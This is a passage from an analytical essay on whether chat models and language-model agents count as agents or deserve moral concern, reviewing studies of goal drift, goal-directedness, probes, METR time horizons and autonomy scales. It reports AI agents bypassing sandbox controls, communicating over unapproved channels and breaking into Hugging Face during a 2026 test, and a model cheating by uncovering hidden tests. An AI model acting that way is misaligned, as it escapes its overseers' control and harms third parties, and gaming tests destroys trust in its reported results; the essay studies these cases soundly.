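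| Lower risk | "Pomeranian": a city's information chatbot | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull": a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | "Wolf": a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

The owner of a Pomeranian must correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. Pit bulls need closer regulation, and people largely tolerate foxes. The group wants governments to keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that would identify a system's owner, permissions and capabilities. He suggests liability like a corporation's for agents that nobody can trace to a person, perhaps with insurance pools or public funds to compensate victims.

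This sorting is useful because nobody needs to settle whether a system is really an agent. But it treats two graded features as if each had only two values, and some examples are hard to place. For example, the Pomeranian is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners they could fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. An owner who followed that advice could have done serious harm.

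Someone can also be accountable for an agent that nobody controls. Harvard Magazine compares the wolves to the OpenAI agents that hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. The agents surprised their developers, but anyone could find out that OpenAI had built them. They were beyond control for a time but still had an owner, so they might fit better among the pit bulls. A dog tag would help identify whom to sue after such an attack but wouldn't prevent it.

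### Could agency ground moral concern?

Whether people could wrong a system is a separate question from who must pay for harm it causes. As Dung explains, a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. On the dominant view, this depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant conscious experiences. Most philosophers agree that sentience is enough for moral status, but fewer agree that it is necessary. Several are sympathetic to the view that some form of agency would also be enough, even without consciousness.

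Dung considers which aspect of agency could support this view, without committing himself to it. A system that seeks and avoids nothing has no interests based on agency. Yet minimal goals aren't enough, because having them doesn't show that success or failure matters to the system in a morally relevant way. Planning adds interests in the more distant future, and death may be bad partly because it frustrates long-term goals. But if a system's goals don't matter morally, extending them further into the future won't change that.

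Reflective endorsement is a better candidate. A being that examines its interests and endorses them cares about them, and perhaps that is why they begin to matter. This can't be the only route to moral status, since a newborn matters even though she can't reflect on her interests.

Those who think sentience is necessary can reply that endorsement without experience is only more processing. If a system feels nothing, the failure of its plans isn't bad for it in the way that pain is bad for a mouse. Peter Singer similarly argued that a stone has no interest in not being kicked along a road, because it can't suffer. But this example doesn't settle the dispute, because a stone has no goals either.

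David Chalmers's example of a "Vulcan", a conscious being that has projects but feels no pleasure or pain, comes closer to separating the two views. It seems monstrous to kill a Vulcan just to get to work sooner, which suggests that pleasure and suffering aren't all that matters. But because the Vulcan is conscious, the example doesn't show that agency would be enough without consciousness. A defender of the sentience view could weaken that view slightly to require only consciousness.

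Someone who remains unsure still has to decide how to treat a system that plans and reflects. The harm from a mistake again depends on the decision. Storing a copy before deleting the system might cost very little, so even a small chance that the system matters could justify it. Giving the system a right to refuse its owner's instructions could burden people much more, so it would be reasonable to ask for better evidence first. A one-in-ten chance that deleting it would be as bad as killing a person is different from certainty that it would be a tenth as bad, because in the first case further evidence could show that deletion would be either harmless or as bad as killing a person.

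## What the criteria and the evidence say about present AI systems

Anyone asking whether it would matter to delete the expense-filing agent first has to work out whether that means deleting the language model, the program that runs it, the notes it has written, or all of these together. They can then ask whether the thing being deleted has goals, acts for reasons or reflects on them. Since 2025 researchers have gathered a fair amount of evidence about goals, but much less about reasons and reflection.

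### The model and the program around it

A trained language model does nothing until a program runs it, so even a chatbot consists of a model and a simple program that picks each word and adds it to the text. A language-model agent has a larger program that also calls tools and stores notes.

The program surrounding a model can greatly affect its performance. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent inside the benchmark's standard program and 99.9 per cent inside a specialised one.

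Persistence can depend on the program too. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents for a set number of items and measured whether they kept working until an outside checker confirmed that there were enough. An agent can fail by submitting duplicates or by announcing too early that it has finished. With a program that tracked the confirmed items, agents succeeded in 69 to 78 per cent of tasks and submitted no duplicates. In some other settings, ordinary programs completed no tasks, while one that tracked the remaining work completed 25 to 50 per cent.

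One could reply that such a program is only a checklist, which helps a pilot fly more safely while the pilot still flies the plane. This reply works well where the model chooses what to do next. It is less convincing where ordinary code counts the items and sends the model back to work until the number is right, because the code then holds the state that specifies how things should be. In List and Pettit's terms, the code supplies some of the motivation, while most of the representation comes from the model.

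The best candidate for the agent is therefore the whole running system, made up of the model, the program and the record of the work so far. If two companies use the same model to file their expenses, each has its own agent. For the chat model, the best candidate is the model plus a single conversation, since nothing else connects a reply to the earlier ones.

### Where the goal is kept

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can lose its goal on a long job. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from the text the model later receives. In "binding drift", the goal is still in the text, but the model loses track of what the goal is about. If the expense-filing agent's notes no longer mention a duplicate claim it was going to cancel, its commitment has drifted. If the notes still mention the duplicate but the agent cancels a different claim, the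 binding has drifted. Better notes would fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) separated the model from its record by replacing the model partway through a task. The agents traded stocks for a fictional fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to cut emissions instead. The drift score ran from 0, when all the money was in stocks that suited the instructions, to 1, when none was. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed close to 0.

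The researchers then gave newer models a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the goal, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in their own runs, drifted too. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini went back to pursuing profit, though only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

The drift doesn't prove that a model lacked a goal. An employee who takes over a colleague's half-finished project may assume the colleague had good reasons for doing things differently. The wording of the instructions also mattered, since GPT-5-mini drifted until the researchers stated explicitly that the whole budget, including stocks the fund already held, had to serve the goal.

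In another experiment, Menon and colleagues edited the original instructions after 15 steps to make the goal cutting emissions, without a message announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

The goal of making a profit therefore seems to have been stored in the text, either in the instructions or in the record of earlier steps. Someone who thinks the model is the agent can answer that training gave it a standing goal of doing what it is told, and that profit was only a means to that goal. On this view, the experiments measure how firmly each model holds the standing goal, which varies a good deal between models.

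### Do models do their best?

A system that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't separate these. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do so by comparing how well a model does with how well it would do if it used its abilities fully:

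$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

*R* is the average result. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong, so it should measure every block several times. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model could average 17.4 centimetres by measuring as well as it can, but averages only 16.8. Its score is its actual gain over the random average divided by its possible gain, which is 1.8 divided by 2.4, or 0.75. A less capable model that could average at most 16.8, and does, scores 1.

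To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued the task without taking more.

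Most models were not fully goal-directed by this measure, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its estimated ability.

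The experiment measures how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, which is only one of the goals it might have, so a low score doesn't show that its goals are weak in general. Companies may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could lead a model to stop measuring early. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who trade off their explicit goals against others, such as saving energy.

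The results are also old for the field. The researchers had to leave out models that reason at length before acting, because these often made up the environment's replies. They also gave the models no notes or planning aids. Repeating the test on a language-model agent that checks its own work would be useful, since a program that required five measurements per block might remove most of the shortfall without any change to the model.

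### What the model represents

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent took a wrong turn because it didn't care about the goal or because it was mistaken about where the goal was. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's internal activity as well as its moves. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. At each turn, it received a current written map of a square grid with walls and a goal, then chose one move.

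The researchers generated 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. They ran the agent ten times on each and compared its moves with the shortest routes. The agent made the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. It did so 100 per cent of the time on open grids and 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the agent had not simply learned to favour certain directions.

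In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. A person who has played many such games might make the same mistake, but describing the agent as simply heading for the goal square would not account for it.

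The researchers trained small separate networks, called probes, to use the model's internal activity to guess what was in each square. The best probe was correct about 70 per cent of the time overall. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was worse at finding walls. The model therefore seems to have an imprecise map of the grid.

The agent may have made some of its mistakes because it was heading for where it took the goal to be. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered. But there are only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by luck. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the recovered map did, at about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent. Arghal and colleagues think this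 is because the recovered map gives one exact position, while the model's own information is vague.

They also trained a probe to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. Using the model's activity from before it began to reason in writing, the probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about once in a thousand attempts. That is a weak baseline, since routes often continue in a straight line, but the result suggests that the model has at least a rough plan. After the written reasoning, the probe predicted the first move much better (66.5 per cent) but long sequences slightly worse.

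These findings support the claim that the model has representational states. They give weaker support to the claim that it has motivational states, because the goal square's location is a fact about how things are, and a model trying to avoid the square would need the same information. The traces of a plan come closer to what List and Pettit require.

It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information that the probes found, because a probe can detect information that plays no part in the model's decisions. When the researchers tested this by altering the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. For anyone who follows Davidson in requiring that reasons cause actions, this uncertainty is the most important gap in the study.

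The agent also saw the whole grid, whereas agents outside a laboratory rarely see their whole environment. When Arghal and colleagues hid the squares it had not yet visited or come near, it walked into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, also returned to known dead ends. The researchers could not tell whether the agents lacked ability or were not pursuing the goal, so they left these cases out of the main study.

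### Long tasks

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known evidence about long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR measures the length by how long a human expert takes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, usually inside the same surrounding program, and fits a curve to the results. We can write such a curve as:

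$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research were still growing quickly and becoming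 harder to measure.

A system can have a longer time horizon without having more agency. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so a pocket calculator that does a clerk's week of arithmetic in a second has an enormous horizon on arithmetic, but nobody thinks that makes it an agent. A ten-year-old would fail nearly all of METR's programming tasks, yet she has projects of her own. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the AI agent worked, because a task that takes a person two hours might take the agent five minutes.

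Horizons are still some evidence of planning and persistence, at least for tasks with results that a computer can check. Many long programming tasks have steps that depend on one another, and an agent that finishes them has usually kept track of its aim and corrected some mistakes.

Some of METR's results also make it unclear which goal an agent is pursuing. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same kind of program. For example, the model found ways to uncover a task's hidden tests. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. An agent that gets a high score by breaking the rules may be pursuing the score rather than the task described in its instructions. METR adds that the wording of the prompts in the surrounding program can affect how often a model cheats, so the tendency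 may not come from the model alone.

AI systems do less well at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. At OpenAI, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to the Russian press report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring the training of a model, but at only 25 per cent of jobs writing code for running models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

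In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such figures that METR's time horizons greatly overstate how long a task AI can manage in real research. He may be right, but measuring how much agents can do on assigned tasks does not show what they do without an assignment.

### Between tasks

Samuel Presgraves, an independent researcher, based a rating scale on that question. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, such as social agency and goal formation. Each system gets one set of ratings for what it does during tasks or conversations and another for what it does between them.

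To score a 4 for the time in between, a system must pass what he calls the Idle-Gap Test. The evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its own internal state. A program that posts a quotation every hour fails because it stops without its timer.

| System | Average during tasks | Average between tasks |
|---|---|---|
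| Claude Code, a programming agent | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Airi, a companion program | 3.71 | 3.86 |

By these ratings, Claude Code does a lot by itself during a task but almost nothing between tasks. It acts between tasks only when a user has scheduled it to. ChatGPT rates slightly higher between tasks because the product, unlike the plain chat model, can do research overnight and run scheduled jobs.

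The figures deserve little weight. Presgraves did all the ratings alone, assessed five of the six systems only from public information, and developed Airi, the system that scored highest. He discloses all this and also warns that the averages assume equal steps between levels. But the contrast between activity and dormancy doesn't depend on his figures, since anyone who knows how these systems work can confirm that most of them stop when a task ends.

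It is less obvious that the dormancy matters. Airi is also woken by a timer, but Presgraves credits it with self-direction because the timer only supplies computing time, and Airi's internal state determines how it uses it. A rater who rejected this distinction would give Airi at most a 2 on the affected dimensions. If the distinction is sound, a programmer could probably make the expense-filing agent pass by waking it every hour and letting it continue based on its notes. That would be a small change to the program and would leave the model unchanged, so dormancy seems to be mostly a product decision by developers.

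Dung's early judgement that language models without additions lack even minimal autonomy and efficacy still holds for the chat model. The expense-filing agent, however, has at least low efficacy on his scale, because it changes records in a company's system while a person only supervises. Its autonomy is more debatable, since someone has to give it a task. But Dung counts programs that play video games as minimally autonomous, and someone has to start those too. The expense-filing agent chooses its own next steps once it has a task, so it should also count as minimally autonomous.

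A language model may also qualify for minimal planning. Dung attributes minimal planning to systems trained by reinforcement learning, because they learn to take steps that bring a reward only later. According to Newsroom America, developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models at coding and mathematics. Dung's argument also applies to these models if their training covers tasks with many steps. High autonomy in Dung's sense would require more, including new goals that no designer intended.

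### Steps that nobody assigned

The clearest recent example of AI agents going beyond their instructions is the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the computer-security abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models bypassed the controls keeping them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unapproved shared message board.

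This is good evidence of persistence. The agents did many different things over several days, and those things are most easily described as serving an aim. The evidence also shows that language-model agents can take steps that no person assigned and that their developer tried to prevent. Anyone who thinks such systems just carry out a fixed list of instructions has to explain where these steps came from.

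The agents' aim is less clear. OpenAI describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company had also said the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Both descriptions could be true if the agents tried to solve the problem by prohibited means. In that case, they adopted new means but not a new final goal, and the incident would not show high autonomy in Dung's sense.

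Whether they intended to break in is a separate question. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was working out what it could do. An agent could have looked for answers intentionally without intending any harm, just as the person who turns on a light intentionally can alert a burglar without meaning to. To call the break-in intentional, we would need evidence that the agent represented the systems as closed to it and went in anyway, and that this representation played the right part in causing what it did.

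Some of the behaviour could also have been closer to habit. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, it had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the intrusion. If similar steps had earned rewards earlier, a model might have repeated them without working out what they would achieve this time. A version of the test for rats could help show whether this happened. Investigators could recreate the situation in a sealed simulation, tell the agents that the result no longer counted, and see whether they stopped.

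The incident also makes it harder to say how many agents there were. On List's account, sharing messages isn't enough to make them a single group agent, just as it isn't for workers on strike. A board that assigned work and settled disagreements would make the group more like a company. Outsiders have had little chance to find out, because the three independent investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI.

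### Verdicts on the two AI cases

The table gives a verdict for each criterion, treating the whole running system as the candidate agent. The fourth column rates the evidence that a system meets or fails the criterion, not the criterion itself. An enactivist and a functionalist could therefore accept every row and still disagree about which criterion determines whether the system is an agent.

| Criterion | Chat model | Language-model agent | Strength of the evidence | What would change the verdict |
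|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability (Floridi and Sanders) | Met for a user, not for an engineer who sees the fixed settings | The same, though its notes make its adaptations last longer | Strong about the behaviour | Agreement on which level of abstraction to use |
| States that represent and motivate (List and Pettit) | Represents the conversation; motivation doubtful | Probably met by model and program together | Moderate: probes find maps and rough plans in one small model | Changing a represented goal and finding that the behaviour does or doesn't follow |
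| Attributing goals predicts behaviour better than rival descriptions (Dennett) | Sometimes, but almost any text fits some goal | Met for many assigned tasks | Moderate to strong | A simple mechanical rule that predicts as well |
| Adapts when its actions have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Unclear, since it only writes text | Probably met if it can learn of the change | Weak: few direct tests | Controlled changes to what its tools do |
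| Maintains itself and has something at stake (Barandiaran and colleagues) | Not met | Not met | Strong | A system that would fall apart unless it acted |
| Minimal autonomy and efficacy (Dung) | Neither | Efficacy met; autonomy met within a task | Strong for efficacy, moderate for autonomy | A requirement that the system also start its own tasks |
| Goal-directed control | Unknown | Plausible | Weak: nobody has run the expense-claim version of the rat experiment | The result of that experiment |
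| Plans that bind later steps (Bratman) | Only within a conversation | Partly met; varies with the model and the program | Moderate: experiments on drift and persistence | Keeping a plan under pressure and dropping it only for good reason |
| Acting for reasons (Davidson) | Open | Open, but more plausible | Weak: no proof that the states which represent reasons cause the actions | Evidence of the right kind of causal link |
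| Reflective endorsement (Frankfurt, Korsgaard) | Not shown | Not shown | Very weak: mostly what the system writes about itself | Revised values that go on to change what it does |
| Legal person or legal representative | No | No | Strong wherever courts have ruled | Legislation |
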